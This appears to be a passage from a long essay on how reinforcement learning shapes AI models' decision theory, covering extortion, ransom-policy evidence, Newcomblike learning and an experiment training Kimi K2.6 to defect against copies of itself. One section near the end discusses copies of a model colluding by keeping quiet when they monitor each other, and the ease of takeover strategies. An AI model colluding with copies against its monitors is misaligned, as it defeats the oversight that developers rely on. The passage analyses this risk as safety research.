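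### Threateners who cannot be deterred

Both cases assume a threatener who predicts well and acts on the prediction. Many real threateners do neither.

When a criminal sends the same ransom demand to every address on a list, *u*/*t* is 1 and refusing deters nobody. A grader who rewards paying when the harm exceeds the demand is then rewarding the right choice. The training signal is biased only to the extent that threateners choose targets by how they expect them to respond.

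Other threateners can predict who will refuse but make their demands anyway. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, stresses that a firm refusal helps only if the other side chooses its policy in response. A threatener who expects most targets to give in can instead commit to the demand without looking at who will refuse, for the same reason that the target commits to refusing without looking at the demand. DiGiovanni adds that a follower of CDT can commit to refusing in advance, so resisting exploitation does not require a different decision theory. But such a commitment does not deter a threatener who never observes it or who ignores it.

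The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, illustrates the danger when neither side of a threat backs down. In a version from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each gets −10. Going straight is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver also goes straight is below 10 per cent. A target that always refuses and a threatener who always carries out the threat are like two drivers who have both committed to going straight. According to the agenda, greater transparency makes the two sides less likely to commit at the same moment, but it also makes a commitment more worthwhile because the other side can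 see it.

A threat may also be a bluff. Carrying one out usually has downsides for the threatener, including the risk of retaliation or prosecution, so they may have little reason to do it after a refusal. (The virus in Counterfactual Blackmail goes off by itself, so this doesn't apply there.) If the threatener follows through with probability *b*, refusing a demand that has already arrived costs an average of $150 million × *b*. Paying $100 million is cheaper only when *b* exceeds 2/3.

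Bluffs create another gap in the data, because a system finds out that a threat was a bluff only by refusing to pay. If it pays, its records will list the payment as a ransom that worked, and a grader may reward it for preventing a harm that was never going to happen.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on a proposal for deflecting threats, uses prompts that tell a model never to give in to ineffective or non-credible threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. In one example of an empty threat, a child tells a parent to repay a $10 debt at once or lose television for a month. In an example of an effective threat, a hacker demands $10,000 for not releasing a company's customer data. The rule is reasonable for a demand that has already arrived. It accounts for the threat's severity and credibility, but not for whether the hacker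 would have picked the company if he had expected it to refuse.

Refusing is the better policy when *b* × *u*/*t* is below *d*/*h*. Once a threat has arrived, refusing is the better act when *b* alone is below *d*/*h*. For a $100 million demand backed by a threatened harm of $150 million, *d*/*h* is about 0.67.

| Chance that the threatener follows through (*b*) | *u*/*t* | *b* × *u*/*t* | Recommendation |
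|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 or less | 0.5 or less | All the theories refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | All the theories pay |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | CDT and EDT pay, FDT and UDT refuse |

As long as refusers are no more likely than payers to face the threat, any demand worth paying as a policy is also worth paying once the threat has arrived. So paying is right on every theory when the threat is credible, the harm is large compared with the demand, and the threatener would probably have targeted a refuser too. This assumes that paying has no bad later effects, such as financing the next attack or earning the target a reputation for giving in. Those effects matter on every theory. The theories give different answers only in the last row, where the threat is credible but the threatener would often have left a refuser alone.

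### Threats and hard bargains

The calculations are harder to apply when a demand looks like ordinary business. Suppose the supplier of a vital component says it will stop deliveries unless a firm pays an extra $100 million, and losing the deliveries would cost the firm $150 million. These are the figures from Counterfactual Blackmail, but few people would call the supplier a blackmailer without knowing more.

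The supplier's costs may have risen so far that it would rather stop production than sell at the old price. It would then send the same letter to any customer, and the firm should pay. Or the supplier may have singled out this firm because its purchasing system always gives in. Then a firm known for refusing would not have received the letter. The right policy depends on whether the sender chose the target for its expected answer, not on whether the demand is called extortion or business. The letter may be identical in both cases, and then neither the system nor a grader reading it afterwards can tell which case it is.

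A firm that refused all such letters would lose some good deals. If a fraction *s* of the senders would not have written to a firm known for refusing, then *u*/*t* is 1 − *s*, and blanket refusal is better only when *s* exceeds one third. Somebody would have to estimate *s*, because letters that were never sent can't be counted.

One common proposal is to accept fair demands and refuse unfair ones with a probability that rises with the unfairness. DiGiovanni doubts that this solves the problem. Two sides can agree that a deal is better than a conflict and still want different deals, and each may think its own terms fair. The proposal works if the other side adopts it too or adjusts its demands in response, but he sees no strong reason to expect either from AI systems that have learned to bargain against different opponents. A developer who trains a system to refuse unfair demands would also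 have to decide what counts as unfair, and the outcome of a single negotiation is weak evidence of whether that decision was right.

### Evidence from ransom policies

Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades. Since 1973, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, mainly to deter kidnapping. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jenkins (2018) reviewed the history of the policy, a database of kidnappings and three later studies. He found little historical evidence that refusal reduces kidnappings, but some evidence that concessions encourage them.

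The database contains 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, an average of about eight a year, with annual totals ranging from one to 19. Counts this small make it hard to detect the effect of a policy. If a change of policy cut the rate from ten a year to eight and nothing else varied except by chance, it would take about 18 years of data on each side of the change for the difference to reach twice its standard error. In reality, much else changed. Most of the victims were taken in conflict zones and high-crime areas, and arresting kidnappers or destroying their groups appeared to reduce kidnapping more than anything governments said about concessions.

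Jenkins also doubts that the policy was clear enough for kidnappers to respond to. Families and companies went on paying ransoms, other governments made concessions to free American hostages, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Some kidnappers may not have known about the policy or believed it. Others did not care about it, because they wanted publicity, a shield against bombing, or money from somebody other than the government. These are all reasons to expect *u*/*t* to be close to 1.

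Statistical studies by economists reach a different conclusion. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings of the factors they examined. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that make concessions at different rates, using a model that lets the underlying rate of kidnapping shift at unknown dates. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

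If the higher estimates measured the difference between paying and refusing, *u*/*t* would be between 0.53 and 0.61. This is a crude reading, since Brandt and colleagues measured the effect of successful negotiations and no country in their study always paid or always refused. A ratio in that range would justify refusal in the $100 million case, where the threshold is 0.67, but deterrence alone would not justify refusal where the ransom is small compared with the value of the life at stake.

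New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined the fates of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States and the United Kingdom, which most strictly refuse to pay, had 225 and 137 hostages, while Italy and France had 148 and 143. These totals are weak evidence about deterrence because they do not adjust for how many of each country's citizens were in dangerous places.

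The harm from refusing concessions is much easier to see than any deterrent effect. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from European Union countries other than Britain were freed, compared with 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. New America argues that the no-concessions policy contributed to the American deaths, while Jenkins thinks that jihadists' particular hostility to the United States is also a major factor. Whatever the policy's share of the blame, a government can count the hostages it failed to bring home but has to estimate how many kidnappings its policy prevented. Forty-five years after the policy began, Jenkins still could not determine whether it deterred kidnappings.

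Counting only the threats against oneself can also make refusal look too good. When the Argentine government took a hard line against kidnappers in the 1970s, urban guerrillas turned to corporate executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Judged by the government's own record, refusing would have seemed to work, even though the companies bore the cost.

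## Predictors: what reinforcement learning teaches when the cases do occur

Feedback on extortion is incomplete because nobody can count the threats that a firm refusal prevented. For Newcomb's problem, a developer can write thousands of versions, run a model on them and score every choice within seconds, long before any decisive case arises. Yet exposure alone does not reliably correct a disposition. Under standard methods, a model trained on many such cases will often learn to take both boxes, even though it earns less and less as it does so.

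### When the environment responds to the policy

The theoretical starting point is a proof in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The paper begins with a self-driving car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days will probably look better, since fewer accidents outweigh the longer journeys. Then a company puts many such cars on the road, all of them careful. Other drivers learn this and cut them off, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The experiment measured the value of a careful day when nobody expects one, which differs from the value of a known policy of careful driving.

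Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend directly on the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is then R(*s*, *a*, π), so the same action can earn a different reward depending on how likely the agent was to choose it.

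Bell and colleagues mainly study continuous processes, in which a small change of policy has a small effect on the environment. They think this is realistic, because a predictor who estimates an agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour will respond gradually as those probabilities change. Unlike in a standard game-theoretic model, other people in the environment don't have to respond rationally.

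In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. One-boxing therefore earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, which is 5 more whatever *p* is. But the policy earns an average of 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

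### Ratifiable policies

The paper's theorems concern value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings in each state, keep updating those estimates, and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner starts by one-boxing 80 per cent of the time. One-boxing earns it 8 on average and two-boxing earns 13, so it takes both boxes more often. By the time it one-boxes only 20 per cent of the time, the averages have fallen to 2 and 7. It ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 a round, half the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

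Bell and colleagues prove that a learner's final policy must be ratifiable if the policy converges, the learner's estimates become accurate for that policy, and the learner ends up choosing only the actions with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is optimal, given that the environment responds to that policy. If the final policy still included an inferior act, the learner would see this from its accurate estimates and drop the act, so the policy would not be final. If the policy left out a better act, the learner would discover that through continued exploration. The theorem covers standard algorithms such as Q-learning, as long as they keep trying every action and adjust their estimates at suitable rates.

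Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, but it can be a very bad one. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two actions, and the rewards for both fall as the agent moves away from choosing each half the time. The reward for the first is always 1 higher than for the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.5 per round. A learner that keeps comparing the actions will drift towards always taking the first, which gets −24 per round.

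The result depends on continued exploration. Without it, any policy of always taking the same action can persist, including one-boxing. A model that always one-boxes at the start of training could therefore keep doing so, and the Newcomb problems in training would not change the disposition it acquired in pretraining.

### When learning never settles

Some problems have a ratifiable policy that some learners cannot reach. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict the traveller's policy and has already gone to the city where he expects the traveller to be. The only ratifiable policy, also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. ε-greedy learners, a common type, nearly always take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally try another. Because they never mix evenly, their policy cannot converge.

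Softmax learners, whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, while escaping him still gives 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners started out choosing fairly randomly and became greedier over 5,000 rounds. In at least 20,000 runs for each speed of change, they reliably reached the best policy if they became greedy slowly enough.

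Slowness doesn't always help. The paper constructs a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally. A softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and the researchers prove that its policy almost surely never converges.

They also consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock would be an excellent policy, since every round would be a draw. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner switches to paper, and then to scissors. In the paper's simulations, ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, with each phase longer than the last. The researchers believe that such learners never settle, but have not proved it.

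These results partly motivated a benchmark for decision-theoretic reasoning, according to one of its developers, and a 2026 project on infra-Bayesian agents takes up the same problems. A parallel literature studies "performative" reinforcement learning, in which the policy changes the rewards and the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, repeated optimisation converges to a performatively stable policy, which is optimal in the environment that it brings about. Performative stability is close to ratifiability and has the same drawback, since a stable policy need not be the best one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the best policy instead.

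### A policy gradient example

Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods, which developers use to train language models, for later work. A simple example comes from the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a post on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationality community. (The post itself reports that a language model, Kimi K2.6, became more sympathetic to CDT after training of this kind.)

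An agent one-boxes with probability *p*, and a predictor who knows *p* sets the reward to 10*p* − *x*, where *x* is 1 if the agent one-boxes on this occasion and 0 if it takes both boxes. The predictor puts more in the first box when *p* is higher, and leaving the second box behind lowers the reward by 1.

| *p* | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.1 |
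| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The average reward is

*J*(*p*) = *p*(10*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(10*p*) = 9*p*,

so its true slope is +9 and the agent should one-box as often as possible. The slope has two parts:

- **−1**, from choosing one-boxing more often while the prediction stays the same: (10*p* − 1) − 10*p*.
- **+10**, from the better prediction that a higher *p* brings.

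A policy gradient method compares acts that all face the same prediction, so it captures only the first part. Each update lowers *p*, which lowers the reward for both acts. The same omission biased training towards paying ransoms, but here the developer has seen every outcome.

The details of the algorithm make little difference. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which reduces noise without changing the expected direction. One participant suggested giving the model a different random string in each episode, so that its probability of one-boxing varied. Another argued, for a simplified network, that this would not help. The argument holds for any network, because the expected update lowers the probability of one-boxing for each string and so lowers the average across strings.

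Some participants thought that an algorithm whose reward falls during training must be broken. Others replied that it works as designed, because the final policy beats the original one against any fixed prediction. A falling reward would at least warn the developer. In realistic training, however, the predictor would be a small part of a larger task, so the total reward could rise as the model improved at the rest of the task, even while the reward from the predictor fell.

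The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same form. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the reward is 1 + 2*p* − *x*, where *p* is now the probability of cooperating. The true slope in *p* is +1, but the update again has slope −1.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with a multi-agent version of GRPO on three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in every game their average rewards converged to the level that greedy play produces.

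### Predicting the act or the tendency

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, expects the opposite result. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she objects to the usual approach to decision theory, which takes a model of the world as given and studies how to choose within it. She argues that an agent has to learn its model, and that a model only has meaning together with a way of learning it. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, she expects any reinforcement learner to end up one-boxing because one-boxing gets it the money. The agent would come to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, which is physically false but fits everything it observes.

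Kosoy and Bell and colleagues reach different answers because they have different predictors in mind. Suppose the predictor foresees the particular act with 99 per cent accuracy. With a reward of 10 for a full box and a penalty of 1 for leaving the other box, one-boxing earns 8.9 on average and two-boxing earns 0.1. Standard training then teaches one-boxing, because one-boxing and two-boxing now usually meet different predictions. Bell and colleagues agree that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version. Kosoy grants that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to deal with, since an agent would struggle to discover by observation that the predictor works this way.

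Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A predictor who has the weights and the prompt, but not the random numbers, can work out how likely the model is to one-box but not what it will do this time. Bell and colleagues consider this version the more realistic one for AI systems. But a developer writing a training exercise could easily build a predictor that is always right, for example by letting the model answer first and filling the box to match. What the model learns would then depend on a programming choice the developer may not have thought about.

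Repetition also changes the problem. If a predictor learns from the agent's past choices, one-boxing now makes the predictor more likely to fill the box later, so a learner that values future rewards has a causal reason to one-box. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy what happens when the agent cares mostly about the current round, or when no rounds remain. She replied that an agent who cares so little about the future should take both boxes. Demski thought this missed something, because a predictor could foresee the agent's choice even in the first or last round, and a predictable one-boxer would then earn more.

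Training often resembles Demski's case, because developers typically score each episode separately, so a choice gets no credit for its effects on later episodes. Even so, learners can come to favour choices that help later episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested learners in a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. The learners were supposed to maximise only the present reward, which favours defecting, but some algorithms learned to cooperate with their future selves.

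Reciprocity can also develop within a long enough episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mix of learning agents and simple fixed strategies, and the agents learned to cooperate. Without the varied pool, or when told at the start whom they were facing, both sides ended up defecting. This cooperation depends on each side being able to respond to the other's moves, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation in a single encounter.

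### Agents that compare policies

An alternative is to let the agent represent environments that respond to its policy. Kosoy helped develop one such approach, infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world and maximises its average value across them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some possibilities without probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those.

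Kosoy uses this kind of reasoning to explain how an agent could learn to resist Evidential Blackmail, in which a message links a payment to a scandal that the payment cannot prevent. Suppose the situation repeats, with the same 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal each time and the same $150 million loss. In one partial model, scandals occur at this rate whatever the agent does, so an agent that refuses is guaranteed an average loss of no more than $0.6 million. In a rival model, there is no scandal whenever the agent pays, which also fits every observation. But this model doesn't specify how often the message will arrive, so it doesn't rule out a scandal with no message, and it guarantees nothing better than a $150 million loss. The agent acts on the better guarantee and refuses.

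Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this type and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contained $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability *p* of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α read that policy and predicted one-boxing with probability

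*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is α, the average reward in dollars is ten times the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus 1 − *p* for the second box. The slope of this reward in *p* is 20α − 11, so one-boxing is the better policy when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently picked the better policy.

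Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the complete payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that in this setting there was nothing to learn. The agent compared a list of policies and chose the best. Worst-case reasoning made no difference, because the agent had no uncertainty to reason about. Any agent that computed the expected reward of each policy from the same information would have given the same answer. The experiment confirms that knowing how a predictor responds to one's policy is enough to solve Newcomb's problem, but a language model in training would first have to learn how the predictor responds.

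The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another experiment, which bears more directly on rare disasters. In each run, one of two options gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent began by assuming that 1 per cent were, its catastrophe rate was 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse. Its median shortfall from the best possible result was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right assumption. The software handles only small problems without a sequence of states, so it is a long way from anything that could train a language model.

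### Changing the training signal

Developers can also keep their usual methods and change what they reward. Participants in the LessWrong discussion proposed three ways to do this, and each can be checked against the simple examples above.

#### Shared team reward

One reply in the discussion proposes rewarding agents for their team's total, which its writer thinks AI companies probably do when they train groups of agents to work together. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let *x* and *y* be 1 if the respective player cooperates and 0 otherwise. The two rewards add up to

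(1 + 2*y* − *x*) + (1 + 2*x* − *y*) = 2 + *x* + *y*.

Each act of cooperation now adds 1 to the reward, so the update has slope +1 and training favours cooperating. This holds as long as two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. If a lone defector received 5 instead of 3, the pair would earn 5 from one-sided defection and only 4 from mutual cooperation, so the shared reward would favour one of them defecting.

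A shared reward changes what the agent wants without teaching it to reason differently. A CDT agent that cares about the total would also cooperate with its twin, because cooperating directly causes the other player's gain. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no score to share, so the reward remains 10*p* − *x* and the model still learns to two-box.

Training on a shared reward may also produce a model that cooperates too readily. Piche and colleagues, who define a summed-reward version of their algorithm, point out that rational opponents will exploit an unconditional cooperator. They found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was cooperative enough for greedy agents to exploit.

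#### Selection between whole policies

Evolution strategies make small random changes to a model's weights, score each altered model by its total reward, and move the weights towards the changes that scored best. In the 10*p* − *x* example, a version that one-boxes 55 per cent of the time earns 4.95 on average, and one that does so 45 per cent of the time earns 4.05. The method therefore shifts the model towards one-boxing, following the true slope of +9. Bell and colleagues report similar results from earlier work, in which learners that assign values directly to policies usually converge to the policy with the best evidential expected value.

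The predictor has to predict the altered model's behaviour. If a slightly altered model plays a prisoner's dilemma against an unaltered copy, the copy's behaviour stays fixed, so the altered model does better by defecting. One commenter noted that both copies need identical changes.

Another participant claimed that this kind of selection would only produce EDT. A reply gave the counterexample of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. If rescue is worth 10, paying costs 1, and the driver's prediction matches her probability *p* of paying, her average result is 10*p* − *p*². This rises until *p* = 1, so selection between policies favours paying. A follower of EDT who is already safe in town would not pay, because paying is no longer evidence that she will be rescued. The reply is therefore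 right, and the resulting behaviour is closer to UDT.

Until recently, such methods seemed impractical for large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) reports the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. This makes the option more realistic, but it doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to score policies on very rare cases.

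Selection between policies can also happen as a by-product of ordinary development, for example if a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. One commenter asked whether selection between groups would outweigh selection within them, as biologists ask about populations. The answer depends on how much the versions differ. Suppose a developer pools the episodes of two versions and rewards acts by their results across the whole pool:

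| One-boxing rates of the two versions | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 4.05 | 4.95 |
| 30% and 70% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

In the second row, most one-boxing acts come from the version that the predictor expects to one-box, so one-boxing tends to coincide with fuller boxes. The gain exceeds the 1 given up by one-boxing once the versions' one-boxing rates are further apart than about 34 and 66 per cent. Versions that have only just branched from the same model will rarely differ that much.

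#### An evaluator that rewards what it expects

In the last proposal, the grader sees which boxes the agent took but not what was inside, and gives the reward it expects given that choice. If it believes the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about individual acts, it will give 8.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, and the model learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld on overseers who assign rewards this way, according to their beliefs about the world.

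This explains a dispute in the discussion, where one participant claimed that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient method) produces EDT and others insisted that it produces CDT. The first participant had Oesterheld's kind of evaluator in mind, and eventually agreed that training on the game's actual payoffs leads to CDT.

The effect depends on the grader's uncertainty. A grader that thinks the model's one-boxing rate is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent will treat one-boxing as evidence of the higher rate, and so of a fuller box. It will expect 4.8 from one-boxing and 4.2 from two-boxing. If it has graded the model often enough to know that the rate is 50 per cent, a single choice won't change its estimate. It will then expect 4 from one-boxing and 5 from two-boxing, and push the model towards two-boxing. This is the tickle defence again, applied to the grader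 instead of the agent. Opening the box has the same effect, because the grader no longer has to estimate what is in it. Better observation helps to correct most mistakes, but here it would remove the only push towards one-boxing.

### Whether causal behaviour is safer

A developer may not want to make any of these changes, because a model that cooperates with its copies in a prisoner's dilemma may also cooperate with them against the developer. One LessWrong commenter, citing the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that reinforcement learning encourages CDT, called this tendency one of the few properties of reinforcement learning, and maybe the only one, that make people safer by default.

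The benefit is clearest when one copy of a model monitors another. Suppose two copies take turns as monitor, and that reporting a misbehaving copy earns the monitor 1, while keeping quiet saves the other copy 2. This gives them the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two CDT agents will report each other if nothing they do now affects how the other treats them later. EDT or FDT agents who recognise each other as copies may both keep quiet. According to the LessWrong post, badly misaligned systems that behave according to CDT could find some takeover strategies harder to carry out.

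Agents who follow CDT can still collude by ordinary means. If they can talk to each other, remember past dealings or punish a partner who reports them, keeping quiet benefits them. One commenter objected that no AI system involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, had raised the alarm. That silence doesn't show which decision theory the systems followed, since these causal incentives could also explain it.

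The same commenter pointed out that developers train groups of agents on shared tasks, where harming a teammate makes the task fail. Such agents might learn to treat teammates well and direct any hostility at outsiders, including people. If so, a shared reward would remove much of the protection that individual rewards give.

CDT also has drawbacks. The post warns of "turf wars" between copies that could weaken a company's internal security, and argues that CDT overlooks possibly crucial ways of avoiding the worst outcomes. A CDT agent also pays in Counterfactual Blackmail, so the disposition that makes a model a more reliable monitor can also make it a more profitable target for extortion. A company could try to get both reliable monitoring and resistance to extortion by training its models towards CDT and binding them in advance to refuse certain threats.

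## Does training on some cases change behaviour in others?

If the decisive case never comes up in training, a model's response to it depends on its pretraining text and on what it learned from other tasks. When a lesson from one kind of case carries over to another, researchers call it "transfer".

Practice on simulated ransom demands might prepare a model for real ones. But standard training methods push a model towards defecting when it plays against copies of itself, and that tendency might also transfer to cases where defecting is undesirable.

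### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning in a Newcomb-like environment would incline a language model towards CDT in general, even on abstract questions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an experiment from August 2026, provides initial evidence that it does. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against other instances of itself.

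| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| **Defect** | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. As in Soares and Fallenstein's version, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two.

The 32 prompts presented this game in different ways. In one, two stallholders at a fair each hold or slash their prices. In another, the crews of two fishing boats limit their catch or strip the lake. Some prompts had no plot. For example, the model wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. Every prompt stated that the other player was an instance of the same model, but none contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "twin".

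In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and each answer earned the average score it would get against the other 15. Suppose that a share *q* of the answers cooperate. In a large group, the two kinds of answer earn

- cooperate: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1
- defect: *q* × 2 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 2*q*

Defecting therefore earns one point more whatever *q* is, while the average for the group is

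*q*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *q*)2*q* = *q*.

When 90 per cent of answers cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.8, a defector earns 1.8 and the group averages 0.9. When 10 per cent cooperate, a cooperator earns −0.8, a defector earns 0.2 and the group averages 0.1. A defector earns one point more than a cooperator in both cases. (In a group of 16 the gap is 17/15 of a point, because no answer plays against itself.) The training method, a variant of GRPO, therefore favoured defection even as the average fell towards zero.

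On half of the prompts, a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 2. Defecting then earns 1 + 8*q* points more than cooperating, where *q* is the share of cooperative answers. The group's average is 9*q* − 8*q*², which peaks at about 2.5 points when 56 per cent of answers are cooperative. A model that always cooperated on these prompts earned 1 point each time, so it could gain by sometimes defecting. Training pushes cooperation below 56 per cent, though, because defecting still earns more than cooperating at the peak.

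The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than retraining the full model, and stopped after 70 steps, when the behaviour had settled. At 512 answers a step, the run used about 36,000 answers.

Kimi's written reasoning about the market stalls illustrates the change. At the first step, it noted that slashing prices is better whatever the other vendor does, then reasoned at length that a copy reading the same sheet would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. It still held its price at step 35. At step 70, it again noted that the other vendor was the same model, but decided that this made no difference in a simultaneous game and slashed its price.

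### How far the lesson spread

When asked for the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT. The researchers also used the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a benchmark Oesterheld and colleagues built. Each answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, two moved the other way, and one moved from neither to CDT-only. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to two only about five times in a million. On balance, about 32 per cent of the EDT-only answers became CDT-only.

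Of the 24 answers that moved to CDT, only three concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays off only if the other player also cooperates) and three were abstract. The training prompts contained no predictors or philosophical questions, so the effect of training extended beyond the kind of case it used.

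But it spread unevenly. One DTBench question mentions that, in a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks whether the model, taking this into account, agrees more with EDT or CDT. On this question, the share of CDT answers rose from 11.8 to 25.4 per cent, so most answers still favoured EDT. The researchers also asked about the twin prisoner's dilemma in two ways:

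| Question | "Yes" before training | "Yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate? | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour? | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperating, so a model with one settled opinion would give the same answer to both questions. Judging by the reasoning the trained model wrote, a mention of LessWrong was enough to make it conclude again that cooperation is rational. If a single word in the prompt can undo a new opinion, a developer can't assume that the opinion will determine how the model acts in an unfamiliar situation.

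All of these tests record what Kimi endorses, not whether it would pay a ransom or take both boxes when something depends on it. One commenter on the post had expected training to produce CDT-like behaviour but not to change which theory a model endorses in the abstract, and asked for a benchmark of behaviour. Another thought the shift made sense because texts generally associate CDT with defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. If that association explains most of the shift, a model that learned to defect would start endorsing CDT whether or not its choices in other situations changed.

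The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. Their games were very simple, and they chose the design to make the effect as easy as possible to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on environments that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more general training with several agents, the push towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although the total amount of such training may be very large compared with 36,000 answers. Deliberate training towards a preferred decision theory might easily override this push. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

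### Where models lean by default

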